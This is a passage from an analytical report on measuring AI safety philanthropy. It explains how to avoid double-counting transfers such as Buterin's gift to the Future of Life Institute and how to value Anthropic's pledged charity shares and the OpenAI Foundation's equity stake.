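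The grants column depends heavily on the unnamed $165 million. If the institute paid it directly to organisations doing the work, the 2022 total would be $287 million, a large spike. An endowment or donor-advised fund still seems the more likely destination.

Over four years, the smoothed column counts $200 million from Buterin's gift, but only about $70 million was paid for work. At the actual pace, the cash would last almost 30 years, before investment gains or losses. A ten-year horizon was a natural guess in 2021, but it assumed spending nearly three times as fast as has happened.

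Some of the fall by 2024 is unrelated to tokens. The *Genealogy* takes its $28 million for Open Philanthropy from the public grants database, although Open Philanthropy's own figure was "about $50 million". It also shows the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving dropping from $42.3 million in 2023 to $24.0 million in 2024, whereas the fund's own chart, which the bulletin quotes, shows a rise from $33 million to $41 million. Using the two funders' own figures for 2024 brings the grants column to $111 million, slightly above its 2021 level, so the one-third decline can disappear. The nominal column would still show a fall of 88%.

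*Historical EA funding data*, which covers effective altruism as a whole, went through a similar correction. Its compiler first found a steady decline after 2022, then withdrew that conclusion after adding funders and grants missing from the first version. Data for recent years is especially likely to be missing grants, because funders publish late. The compiler had also estimated some 2025 totals by doubling half-year figures, which is accurate only if a funder spends evenly through the year.

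The table's 2025 figure for Open Philanthropy, by then called Coefficient Giving, is the $351 million it says it committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. This scope is wider than that of the earlier figures, so comparing 2025 with 2024 does not give a growth rate. Even without volatile gifts, estimates for 2025 differ widely. Chuzeville's baseline is $220 million, while the bulletin's rows add up to about $566 million, with some overlap between rows. With a total this large, how to record Buterin's gift matters much less than which of Coefficient's programmes to include.

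### One dollar, six entries

Suppose a dollar from Buterin's tokens ends up paying a researcher in 2024. On the way there it could appear in public tax returns as:

1. a contribution to the Future of Life Institute in 2021
2. a grant by the institute to its related endowment, the Lightcone Foundation, in 2022
3. revenue of the Lightcone Foundation in 2022
4. a grant by the Lightcone Foundation back to the institute in 2024
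5. a contribution to the institute in 2024
6. a grant by the institute to the researcher's employer in 2024

Only the last entry is a payment for work. Counting only grants doesn't solve the problem, because three of the six entries are grants. The institute and the Lightcone Foundation together reported about $459 million of grants from 2021 to 2024. If the unnamed $165 million is still in an endowment or donor-advised fund, only about $44 million of the $459 million had reached outside organisations that do the work, so that total is roughly ten times too high.

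According to Manifund, Trace draws on the institute's grant list and tax returns, and on the Lightcone Foundation's tax returns. Anyone using Trace's records to calculate a yearly total should check for these transfers first.

The rule that prevents the double count is to count a dollar once, in the year it reaches somebody who will spend it on the work, and to enter every earlier transfer as zero. For a group of funders, this comes to:

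yearly spending = all payments made by the group − payments from one member of the group to another

The group has to include endowments, donor-advised funds, and any charity that passes money on. A payment into a donor-advised fund doesn't count until the fund makes a grant. If the fund doesn't publish its grants by account, the compiler should report the money as waiting to be granted rather than guess a year. A funder's spending on its own programmes counts as work. Compilers differ on whether the cost of running a grantmaker should count too, and either choice is fine if applied to every funder.

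When one funder gives to another, a compiler should deduct the transfer from the first funder's total to avoid counting it twice. For example, Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the 2022 funding for the Long-Term Future Fund, a small grantmaker that closed in 2026, according to EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023), a report on its grants. Deducting that money from the fund's total would mean deciding which of its grants Open Philanthropy paid for, and many grants have several donors. An earlier version of the effective altruism series dropped every GiveWell grant that named Open Philanthropy as a donor, which also removed other donors' money. The 2025 update deducted the money from Open Philanthropy's total instead.

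Some recipients run their own programs and also make grants, so the compiler has to split what they receive. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, got $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025 for three years of general support. By 1 November 2026 it had made $9.15 million in grants, almost all of it in 2026. The compiler should take any part of those grants that came from Coefficient's money out of Coefficient's 2025 figure and count it in 2026. The part of Coefficient's gift that pays BlueDot's own staff should stay in Coefficient's row, ideally spread over the three years.

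Recipients' announcements create another overlap. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research organisation's supporters.

 

The $30 million in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* is already in the funders' totals. It is a sum of commitments, so some of the money may arrive in later years. A compiler should use such announcements to check funders' lists for missing grants, and add only the money that no funder has reported.

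A balance check catches most remaining mistakes. A charity's money at the end of the year should equal its money at the start, plus gifts and investment returns, minus everything it paid out. If a compiler's entries imply that a charity has spent more than it ever had, the compiler has probably counted a transfer twice.

### What a published total should disclose

A reader should be able to recalculate the total with a different price or method. That takes five disclosures for each volatile gift large enough to change a year's figure:

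- **Units.** Give the number of tokens or shares and where the count comes from. If nobody has published it, as with Buterin's gift to the institute, say so and give the reported dollar value instead.
- **Price.** State the price per unit and its source, such as a daily average, a closing price or the charity's actual proceeds. An entry based on proceeds should also give the nominal value, so that a reader can see the difference.
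- **Date.** Give the valuation date and the date on which the compiler copied the data. Funders revise old years. Coefficient's 2025 figure for one fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million within weeks in autumn 2026, apparently because it re-dated or reclassified grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund cut its 2026 recommendations by about $1.4 million in the fortnight after announcing them.
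- **Method.** Say which of the four ways of booking the total uses, what share of the gift counts as AI safety, and which transfers the compiler removed. A change of method between years needs a visible break in the series.
- **Range.** Show how far the year's total moves under the other plausible assumptions, and name the one that matters most. For the institute's payments in 2022, the range is $26 million to $191 million, and almost all of it depends on who received the unnamed $165 million.

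## Counting the Anthropic shares promised to charity

Buterin completed his gift in 2021, so the open questions about it concern cash and timing. Most of the Anthropic shares promised to charity still belong to the people or the company that promised them. Before multiplying by a share price, an estimator has to find out how many shares were promised and who could still back out.

Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each on 18 November 2026. The stock opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $97.17, according to Canelakes. It closed at $88.91 on Friday 20 November and at $87.64 on Monday 23 November. The shares promised to charity fall into three pools: the founders' pledge, the employees' pledges together with the company's match, and the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

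### The legal status of each pool

The founders' pledge is the largest pool of promised shares and the least binding. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, quotes the prospectus, in which the seven founders pledge "80% of their personal equity in Anthropic" to philanthropy. The prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and leaves open the timing and the recipients, which could include charities, private foundations and donor-advised funds.

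Press reports disagree about what the 80% applies to. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, says the founders pledged 80% of their "equity". An Associated Press report published the same week in Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*, says they pledged 80% of their "wealth". It also counts five co-founders besides Dario Amodei, the chief executive, instead of six. The prospectus is the better source on both points.

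Pledges of 80% of wealth and 80% of equity give nearly the same number today, because almost all of the founders' wealth is probably in Anthropic shares. They differ once a founder sells. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, sold some shares in April 2026. Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*, a Russian trade news item, reports that all seven founders planned to sell about 3.3 million shares each in the listing. At $83 a share, that is about $274 million per founder before tax. A pledge of 80% of wealth covers that cash, but a pledge of 80% of equity may not, depending on the date at which the equity is measured. The amount at stake is about 1.4% of the pledge, but it would be much larger if a founder sold half of the shares and kept the money.

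The founders would keep control of the company after giving the shares away. A special share held by their own LLC carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. According to Sataua, a founder stays in that LLC by keeping 2% of the ordinary shares held at the listing. The fear of losing control that makes some company founders slow to give should therefore matter less here.

The employees' pool combines vested shares that employees give to charity with matching shares from the company. Canelakes reports a match of 3-to-1 for longer-serving staff and 1-to-1 for newer ones. Protos, a crypto news site that went through the prospectus, reports that the lower rate applies to people whose offer letters came on or after 17 May 2024. The company owes no match until an employee transfers the pledged shares, so if an employee at the higher rate drops a pledge of one share, charity receives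 four fewer shares.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by the blogger thezvi, describes a class of staff shares that have no economic value but carry votes on certain special matters. Employees receive them almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This gives them a reason to pledge early, so the total pledged is a weaker guide to how soon they will give.

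The Public Benefit Fund is an LLC that Anthropic announced in October and into which it put 846.8 million shares. These were 5% of its fully diluted shares at 30 June, a count that includes shares promised but not yet issued, such as staff options. The fund's shares still count as a pledge because Anthropic owns the fund outright, though the fund looks firmer than the founders' pledge because it already has its shares.

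It is unclear how the fund will raise money. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told the Associated Press that it might sell shares or, eventually, rely on dividends (Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). A fund that spent only dividends could hold $74 billion of shares and give away very little for years.

The Nasdaq price of Class A shares is the right one for all three pools, even though the fund and the match both use Class N shares, which have no vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N shares have the same rights as Class A shares except for voting and conversion, and they generally turn into Class A when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer.

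### The founders' 1.70 billion shares

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each founder's holding at 30 September 2026. The holdings range from 241.4 million shares for Daniela Amodei to 245.3 million for Dario Amodei, and total 1.70 billion. Eighty per cent of that is 1.36 billion shares, worth $113 billion at the listing price of $83.

The Associated Press valued the same pledge at $112 billion in a story carried by KSL. The difference probably comes from rounding or from which shares are counted. Sataua's count is about 1.69 billion shares, which gives $112 billion. Subtracting the shares that the founders planned to sell in the listing gives $111 billion.

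The list includes certain stock options and restricted stock units (shares that staff receive once they have worked for a set time) and, in Dario Amodei's case, shares that belong to other people but that he can vote. His total is about 2.5 million shares above the average of the other six, so if his own stake is similar to theirs, including other people's shares adds at most $0.2 billion to the estimated pledge. Tables of this kind usually count only the options and units that a person can turn into shares within 60 days, so any awards due later would add to the total.

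The seven founders own about 9.5% of Anthropic after the listing, counting all share classes and shares not yet issued. Astera reports that each keeps about 3.2% of the Class A shares, or about 22% for the seven, but Class A makes up only about 7.5 billion of the company's roughly 18 billion shares. The $1.5 trillion valuation covers every share, including the Class N shares held by Google and Amazon. Multiplying it by 22% therefore overstates the founders' stake at $330 billion, and 80% of that is $264 billion, more than twice the correct figure.

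### The employees' 242 million and the company's 550 million

No equivalent list exists for employees. The usual figures come from TechCrunch, a technology news site, which estimated on 19 November that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock and that this would draw about $53 billion in matches. Canelakes gives both figures and the share price used to calculate them, about $95.

Dividing by $95 turns these into about 242 million pledged shares and 558 million matching shares, or 2.3 matching shares for each one pledged. The ratio falls between 1 and 3 because both match rates are in use. Suppose the company owes 550 million matching shares, 84% of them at the 3-to-1 rate:

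- 462 million matching shares at 3-to-1 need 154 million pledged shares
- 88 million matching shares at 1-to-1 need 88 million pledged shares

Pledges at the two match rates total 242 million shares, worth $23 billion at $95 each. The match is worth $52 billion, close to TechCrunch's figure. The estimate of pledged shares depends heavily on the assumption that 84% of the matching shares are at 3-to-1. If all 550 million matching shares were at 3-to-1, employees would have pledged only 183 million shares, worth $17 billion. If all were at 1-to-1, they would have pledged 550 million, worth $52 billion.

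Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and about half of them take part in the programme. If only current staff had pledged, 242 million shares would average about 91,000 per participant, or $8 million at the price on 23 November. That average is believable given how far the share price has risen, though early employees must account for most of the pledged shares.

### What the $156 billion leaves out

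TechCrunch's headline figure of $156 billion includes the employees' pledges, the match and the Public Benefit Fund, but not the founders' pledges. At $95 a share, the fund's 846.8 million shares are worth $80 billion, and adding the other two amounts, $23 billion and $53 billion, accounts for the full $156 billion.

The two figures are easy to confuse because the headline of Canelakes's article gives the founders' $112 billion, while the article explains the $156 billion. Treating the smaller figure as part of the larger one leaves out more than $100 billion, and adding them gives $268 billion, which mixes a price of $83 with a price of $95. The table uses one price at a time, with values in billions of dollars.

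| Pool | Shares (millions) | At $83 (listing price) | At $87.64 (23 November) | At $97.17 (first close) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% | 1,361 | 113.0 | 119.3 | 132.3 |
| Employees' pledges | 242 | 20.1 | 21.2 | 23.5 |
| Company match | 550 | 45.7 | 48.2 | 53.4 |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 | 70.3 | 74.2 | 82.3 |
| Total | 3,000 | 249.0 | 262.9 | 291.5 |
| Total without founders | 1,639 | 136.0 | 143.6 | 159.2 |

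The last row reproduces the $136 billion and $144 billion that Canelakes gives for the same two prices.

Anthropic puts the three pools together at "roughly 20%" of its shares. The 3 billion shares in the table are 17.7% of the 16.9 billion that existed on a fully diluted basis in June. The difference of 2.3 percentage points is about 390 million shares, worth $34 billion. Anthropic may have rounded up or used a smaller count of total shares, or employees may have pledged more than TechCrunch estimated. I would not add the difference to the total, but the employees' row could be too low.

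All these values are nominal, and the share price used to calculate them comes from trading in a small part of the company. The 980 million shares sold in the record listing are about 5.5% of the total. The three pools hold three times as many, so selling even a third of them would mean finding buyers for as many shares as were sold in the listing.

The fund could also grow, because Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 listing price, which puts the first step near $124.50. At that price the existing shares would be worth $105 billion, and a further 2%, or about 340 million shares on the June count, would add $42 billion. The fund would gain 40% on the day the board acted, with no change in the share price. It is unclear where the second step falls. It would be $166 if each step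 is half of the baseline, or about $187 if the steps compound. The board does not have to add any shares, so an estimator should leave them out until it does.

### One pledge at eight prices

The next table multiplies the founders' 1.36 billion pledged shares by Anthropic's share price on different dates. The first five prices come from Protos and the last three from Canelakes.

| Date | Source of the price | Price per share | Founders' 80% |
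|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Series E funding round | $5.61 | $7.6 billion |
| September 2025 | Series F | $14.10 | $19.2 billion |
| February 2026 | Series G | $25.91 | $35.3 billion |
| May 2026 | Series H | $58.90 | $80.2 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | Board's valuation | $71.43 | $97.2 billion |
| 18 November 2026 | Listing price | $83.00 | $113.0 billion |
| 19 November 2026 | First day's close | $97.17 | $132.3 billion |
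| 23 November 2026 | Close | $87.64 | $119.3 billion |

The value of the pledged shares rose from about $8 billion in March 2025 to $132 billion at the close of the first day of trading. Every row has the same number of shares, so none of the $125 billion increase comes from new pledges or donations. The value fell by $13 billion over the next two trading sessions.

The rise also explains why published figures for the same pledge are so far apart. Sataua's $79.4 billion, from 26 October, is based on the Series H price, while the $112 billion figure from a month later is based on the listing price. Chuzeville's $78.3 billion, from July, is also consistent with the Series H price. Transformer's $37.8 billion, from March 2026, is 7% above the table's figure for Series G. The prospectus was not yet public in March, so anyone writing then had to guess the founders' stake.

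Holding the share count fixed is a simplification, because the founders who sold in April owned slightly more before then, and the first two rows show what the shares were worth before Amodei set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay. The simplification is harmless for the table's main purpose, which is to separate changes in share price from changes in generosity.

Funding rounds sell preferred shares, but the founders hold ordinary shares, which can be worth much less. Some evidence suggests that the gap was small at Anthropic. In April 2026 the company arranged a tender offer in which insiders, including the Amodeis, sold shares at $25.91 each, the same price investors had paid in the Series G round two months before. That price was soon out of date, since Series H investors were paying more than twice as much by late May.

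Counting shares also avoids the dilution problem that complicated the FTX estate's stake. Between the Series F round and the listing, Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold, from $183 billion to about $1.5 trillion, while its share price rose less than sixfold. Dividing each valuation by its share price gives about 13 billion shares in September 2025 and 18 billion in November 2026. The founders' 1.70 billion shares were 13% of the first total and 9.5% of the second. Applying the 2025 percentage to the 2026 valuation would overstate the pledge by more than a third.

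The share count and the share price also have to be both from before a stock split or both from after it. Anthropic split each share into ten on 17 September 2026. All the prices in the table are adjusted for this, but some quotes are not. Protos found a data provider still showing $908 a share in late October, which is $90.80 after the split. Multiplying $908 by the post-split number of shares the founders pledged would give $1.2 trillion.

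The split also helps to value the stake that FTX's estate sold in 2024. The roughly 45 million shares would be about 450 million now, if there has been no other split, and would be worth $37 billion at $83 each. They are only 2.5% of the company, so share issues since 2024 have diluted the original 8% by about two-thirds. Assuming 30% dilution would have overstated the stake's value more than twofold.

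### Where the $71.43 comes from

Anthropic left the share price blank in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. Protos relied on a footnote about the employee match to work out the price the board had been using.

1. In August, employees gave shares to charity, and the company recorded an expense of $2 billion in the third quarter for the shares it owed as a match.
2. In October it settled the debt with about 28 million Class N shares.
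3. $2 billion divided by 28 million shares is $71.43 a share.

The method is sound, because the matching plan requires the company to value the shares at fair market value, as its administrator determines "in good faith". The result may be less precise than Protos's range of $69.52 to $73.35 suggests. That range allows for rounding, but it assumes the 28 million figure is correct to the nearest 100,000. If the figure is correct only to the nearest million, the range is about $68 to $75. If the company also rounded the expense to the nearest billion, the range is $53 to $91.

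Two other prices make a figure in the low seventies plausible. After 30 June the board granted about 91 million restricted stock units and valued them at $5.8 billion, or roughly $64 each. On 9 October, Nasdaq Private Market, which handles trades in unlisted companies, indicated a price of $85.10. The date of the $71.43 figure is a little less certain. Protos gives it as 30 September, but the gifts were made in August, and the expense might reflect the value then.

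The board's price of $71.43 includes a marketability discount and was 14% below the listing price seven weeks later. That gap doesn't measure the discount, because investors also learned a good deal about the company in those weeks. The board's price is useful for valuing that autumn's gifts and matches, but the Nasdaq price is the right one for valuing the shares today.

### When the shares can move

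Most holders face a lock-up of up to 180 days. The full period runs from the date of the final prospectus, 18 November 2026, to 17 May 2027. The lock-up could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its results for the first quarter of 2027, but only by a few weeks at most because those results cannot come out before April. The Associated Press story on KSL confirms that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until the spring.

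The founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days, until 18 November 2027, or until some time after the third-quarter results, which cannot come before October. Some of their shares become eligible for release after about 180 days. Canelakes does not give the proportion, so an estimate of what the founders could give in the summer of 2027 has to rely on the underwriting section of the prospectus.

If Anthropic's share price has an annual volatility of 50%, there is about a two-in-three chance that in a year it will be between 61% and 165% of today's level. That would put the founders' pledge, currently worth $119 billion, between $72 billion and $197 billion. The 50% may be too low for a stock that moved by more than $20 a share between its first trade and its third close.

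Even after the lock-up, founders who are directors or senior executives will face a quarterly limit on how many shares they can sell. The limit is one per cent of the Class A shares, or about 75 million, unless heavy trading raises it. Each founder has pledged about 194 million shares, so at that limit, such a founder would need at least three quarters to sell the pledged shares and give away the cash.

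The fund has no published timetable. Anthropic has promised to say more in the coming months about how it will run the fund and which valuations will trigger the extra 2%.

### Gifts already made

The August gifts by employees are the largest completed transfer that can be identified. The company matched them with 28 million shares. Employees gave about 9 million shares if every gift was matched 3-to-1, or 28 million if every gift was matched 1-to-1. Together with the match, charities received between 37 million and 56 million shares, worth $2.7 billion to $4.0 billion at $71.43 a share.

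That is several times what all donors together gave to AI safety in 2025, on any of the published estimates, yet it has attracted far less attention than the $156 billion. But the shares have probably not funded much work yet. Anthropic has arrangements with donor-advised funds such as Daffy, and some of the shares may still be held there. The charities holding shares may also have signed lock-up agreements. It is also unclear whether TechCrunch's $23 billion of pledges still includes the August gifts. If it does, adding the two could count up to 28 million employee shares twice.

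Another completed gift is outside the three pools. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who fund Coefficient Giving, were early investors in Anthropic. In 2025 they transferred their stake to a nonprofit they have not named.

Anthropic's other recent commitments are in cash and are small by comparison:

- $200 million to study and address AI's effects on the labour market.
- $150 million for Claude Corps, a fellowship that places people at the start of their careers in nonprofits to help them use AI.
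- $50 million to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation, for nonprofits in the Bay Area through 2027. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a shelter, the charity GLIDE and a firefighters' toy programme.
- $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

According to a company spokesperson, the $50 million did not come from the Public Benefit Fund. The fund has also ruled out using its shares for lobbying or political giving. Only the $40 million clearly goes towards AI safeguards, and Canelakes classes it as policy spending, not charity. A compiler who counts advocacy as AI safety work should list it separately from philanthropy, because the money comes from a company with a direct interest in the rules.

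The first gift from a founder may be unrelated to AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 20 November that at least one co-founder would donate within weeks to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. A gift made that soon would presumably be in cash, perhaps from shares sold in the listing, because the remaining shares are locked up.

### What the gifts cost shareholders

The founders and employees give from their own holdings, which costs other shareholders nothing. The company provides the shares for the match and the fund, so every owner, including the founders, bears the cost. The match and the fund together come to about 1.4 billion shares, or between 7% and 8% of the company after the listing, depending on whether the official share count already includes them. At the price on 23 November, these shares are worth $122 billion.

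In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg highlighted the non-cash expense in the figures that Anthropic gave prospective investors. The company pays the match in shares, which dilutes other shareholders. The 28 million shares issued in October reduced their stakes by less than 0.2%.

The effect on reported profit is much larger. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was about $1.8 billion, or 11% of its $16.8 billion revenue, which is slightly less than the $2 billion match. If employees eventually give everything they have pledged and the share price stays at $87.64, the remaining matches would create an expense of $46 billion to $48 billion, compared with revenue of $35 billion for the twelve months to September.

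Buyers in the listing knew about both the match and the 5% for the fund, so the Nasdaq price should already reflect them. Subtracting the dilution from the value of the founders' pledge would count it twice. A later decision to add another 2% would cause new dilution, and part of that loss would fall on the founders' pledged shares.

The match expense is also the best way to follow employees' gifts from now on. Anthropic will publish accounts every quarter. Dividing the match expense by the share price at the time gives the number of matching shares, and dividing that by 2.3 gives the rough number of shares employees gave. For the August gifts, this comes to about 12 million shares. If the lock-up ends in the spring of 2027 and employees give soon afterwards, the expense should rise sharply in the second-quarter accounts, months before any donor-advised fund files a return.

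## Counting the OpenAI Foundation's stake and other laboratory shares

It is hard to estimate what the OpenAI Foundation's stake is worth after several rounds of new investment, and how much of it the Foundation will ever turn into grants. An estimator doesn't have to judge whether a donor will keep a promise, because the Foundation already owns its shares.

### How a charity came to own a quarter of OpenAI

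OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, which it controlled and which capped investors' profits. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the arrangement that replaced this in October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company in ordinary shares. Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the company.

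A valuation has to start from what the Foundation owns now, even if critics are right that the nonprofit got a bad deal. One of them, thezvi, argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had held most of the rights to future profits and gave up many of them, along with much of its control.

Unlike Anthropic's founders, the Foundation can't decide to keep its shares for private use, so its fulfilment rate is 100%. It still decides when to sell and what to fund, so most of the uncertainty is in the payout rate.

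No law sets a minimum for that payout rate. The New York Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), notes that the 5% rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it is not a private foundation. Under that rule, the foundation would have had to pay out about $7 billion a year, based on its equity at the end of 2025.

### Why 26% of the latest valuation is too much

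Chuzeville's model values the OpenAI Foundation's stake at $221.5 billion, which is 26% of the $852 billion valuation of March 2026. This is too high. The $852 billion is a post-money valuation, according to The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026), so it includes $122 billion of new shares. The Foundation didn't buy any of them, so its percentage fell.

The simplest correction is to use OpenAI's value before the new money, $730 billion. The Foundation's 26% was worth $190 billion at that price, or about 22.3% of the company after the investment. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), which announced the first $110 billion of the round in February 2026, put the stake at "over $180 billion". That is about 24.7% of $730 billion, so either OpenAI rounded down or earlier share issues had already reduced the 26%.

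The latest price is less certain. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that investors had wired the first part of a new round by 6 November. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, citing CNBC, puts the total a few days later at $15 billion. The Rio Times found no written confirmation from OpenAI and warns that the $1.25 trillion and $852 billion valuations may not have been calculated on the same basis.

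The table's last column gives a range for the Foundation's stake, with OpenAI's figure of "over $180 billion" as the low end. All values are nominal.

| Date | Company valuation | 26% of the valuation | Allowing for new shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $130 billion | $130 billion |
| February 2026, before the new money | $730 billion | $190 billion | $180–190 billion |
| March 2026, after the new money | $852 billion | $222 billion | $180–190 billion |
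| November 2026, reported | $1.25 trillion | $325 billion | $260–280 billion |

The February and March rows have the same final value because the share price didn't change between them. Using 26% for November overstates the Foundation's stake by between $45 billion and $65 billion. Shares issued to staff since March would lower the last figure a little further.

OpenAI first sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but that was an asking price and shouldn't be used to value the company. Investors did put in money at $1.25 trillion, although the $15 billion raised is only 1.2% of that valuation. The $1.25 trillion figure may also be out of date. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) appeared beside a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, with quarterly performance nearly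 20% below internal projections.

Adjusting for the usual gap in value between preferred and ordinary shares is probably unnecessary. OpenAI states that all its shareholders have held the same type of stock since the restructuring, so the gap should be small unless investors in the 2026 rounds negotiated better terms.

### The warrant

The Foundation reported $167 billion of assets on its tax return for 2025, which made it the largest American charity by assets. Of this, $140.2 billion was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to more shares. Those rights appear to be the warrant that the Foundation received in the restructuring, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing, calls them that.

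A warrant is a right to obtain shares later on set terms. The Foundation's warrant pays out only if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, and the further the price is above that threshold, the more shares the Foundation gets. Reaching the threshold requires growth of 16.6% a year from October 2025. Based on the November figures, the price has already roughly doubled, so the remaining fivefold rise would require growth of about 12% a year until 2040.

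The $26.8 billion is therefore an estimate of what that chance is worth, and the Foundation can't spend it on grants in the meantime unless it sells or borrows against the warrant. An estimator should list it separately and leave it out of any pool used to project spending. The estimator also can't update the figure by scaling it with the share price, because the warrant's value rises faster, in percentage terms, than the shares.

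### $25 billion committed, several hundred million paid

The Foundation's largest commitment is $25 billion, announced in October 2025 for two programmes, curing diseases and "AI resilience". The Foundation gave no time frame (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026), and its website does not split the sum between the two programmes. Spread over ten years, the commitment would come to $2.5 billion a year. At the current pace of about $1 billion a year, it would take 25 years to fulfil.

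The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment is a fixed dollar amount, whereas Anthropic's founders promised a percentage of their shares. The commitment equaled 19% of the Foundation's stake in October 2025 and equals about 9% now, because the shares have risen in value.

In March 2026 the Foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. This includes early payments toward the $25 billion, so adding the two would count some money twice. By early December it had approved $1 billion of grant commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网. Payments normally lag behind approvals when grants run for several years.

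These amounts are far larger than anything the nonprofit gave before. It granted $7.6 million in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025, with nearly all of the 2025 money going through one fund for community organisations. Even that fund's commitment differed from its grants for the year. OpenAI launched it in September 2025 at $50 million, awarded $40.5 million in December, and later granted the remaining $9.5 million, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

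It is unclear where the Foundation gets the cash for its awards. It had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025, which couldn't have covered that year's awards, let alone those of 2026. If the Foundation sold shares, an estimator has to reduce the number of shares counted in its stake. If the company donated the money, the stake is intact, but the donation came partly at the expense of the other shareholders. The Foundation's 2026 tax return should show which happened, though it may not appear until late 2027.

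### How much goes to AI safety

The main programmes that the Foundation announced in 2026 add up to about $655 million:

| Programme | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Alzheimer's research | April | $100 million |
| Jobs and economic futures | May | $250 million |
| AI resilience | June | more than $130 million |
| Public data for health | September | more than $125 million |
| Community organisations, second round | October | $50 million |

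The resilience figure comes from Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026), which relays a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. This is a poor source for such an important number, and a grant list would be much better. About $345 million of the approved $1 billion doesn't appear in the table, so the resilience programme may have grown since June.

Resilience is also a wider category than catastrophic risk from AI. Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* lists its first four areas as biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effect on children. An even split of the $130 million would give model safety about $33 million. Adding biosecurity and cybersecurity would bring the total to $98 million, although some of that work would be useful against natural pandemics or ordinary hackers. AI safety would receive 3% of the $1 billion approved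 if only model safety counted, 10% if biosecurity and cybersecurity were included, and 13% if the whole programme counted.

The share of the OpenAI Foundation's grant money going to AI safety fell from 26% in 2024 to at most about 1% in 2025. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) identifies two safety grants within the $7.6 million for 2024: $1 million to a fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley. In 2025, community grants made up nearly all of the total. Neither year is a good guide to the foundation's current giving, because it has since hired a new staff and approved more than 20 times as much money.

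If the Foundation has paid $300 million to $500 million in 2026, one reading of "several hundred million", and 3% to 13% of that went to AI safety, its AI safety spending comes to $9 million to $65 million. The top of this range is about 0.02% of the stake. In Chuzeville's base case, the Foundation supplies $3.17 billion a year from 2028, 24 times the total for the resilience programme announced in June.

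### Is the stake for sale?

The Foundation controls OpenAI through special voting and governance rights that only it holds, which let it appoint the company's whole board and replace directors at any time. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that the agreements with the attorneys general gave the nonprofit a veto over new models. None of this seems to depend on owning exactly 26%, so the Foundation could probably sell a good part of its shares and keep control. An estimator who valued the stake at zero because it is "held for control" would confuse the shares with the special rights.

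The Foundation may not sell much of its stake soon, because most of its directors also sit on the company's board and a large sale might alarm other investors while the company needs to raise money. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* describes a coalition of more than 60 organisations that worries about the Foundation's closeness to the company.

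Finding buyers would also be hard. OpenAI wanted $30 billion in the autumn and had raised half of that by mid-November, at a lower price than it first asked. To pay the $25 billion commitment all at once, the Foundation would have to sell more shares than OpenAI had managed to sell. A stock market listing would help, but OpenAI has delayed it. In early November, traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance of no listing in 2026 at 97.6%.

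The discount for selling the whole stake hardly matters for estimates of current spending, because raising $1 billion a year takes about 0.4% of the shares, or about 0.5% at a 30% discount. These estimates depend almost entirely on what the Foundation decides to spend, so a sensible one starts from its approvals and payments and shows the $260 billion to $280 billion separately as nominal wealth.

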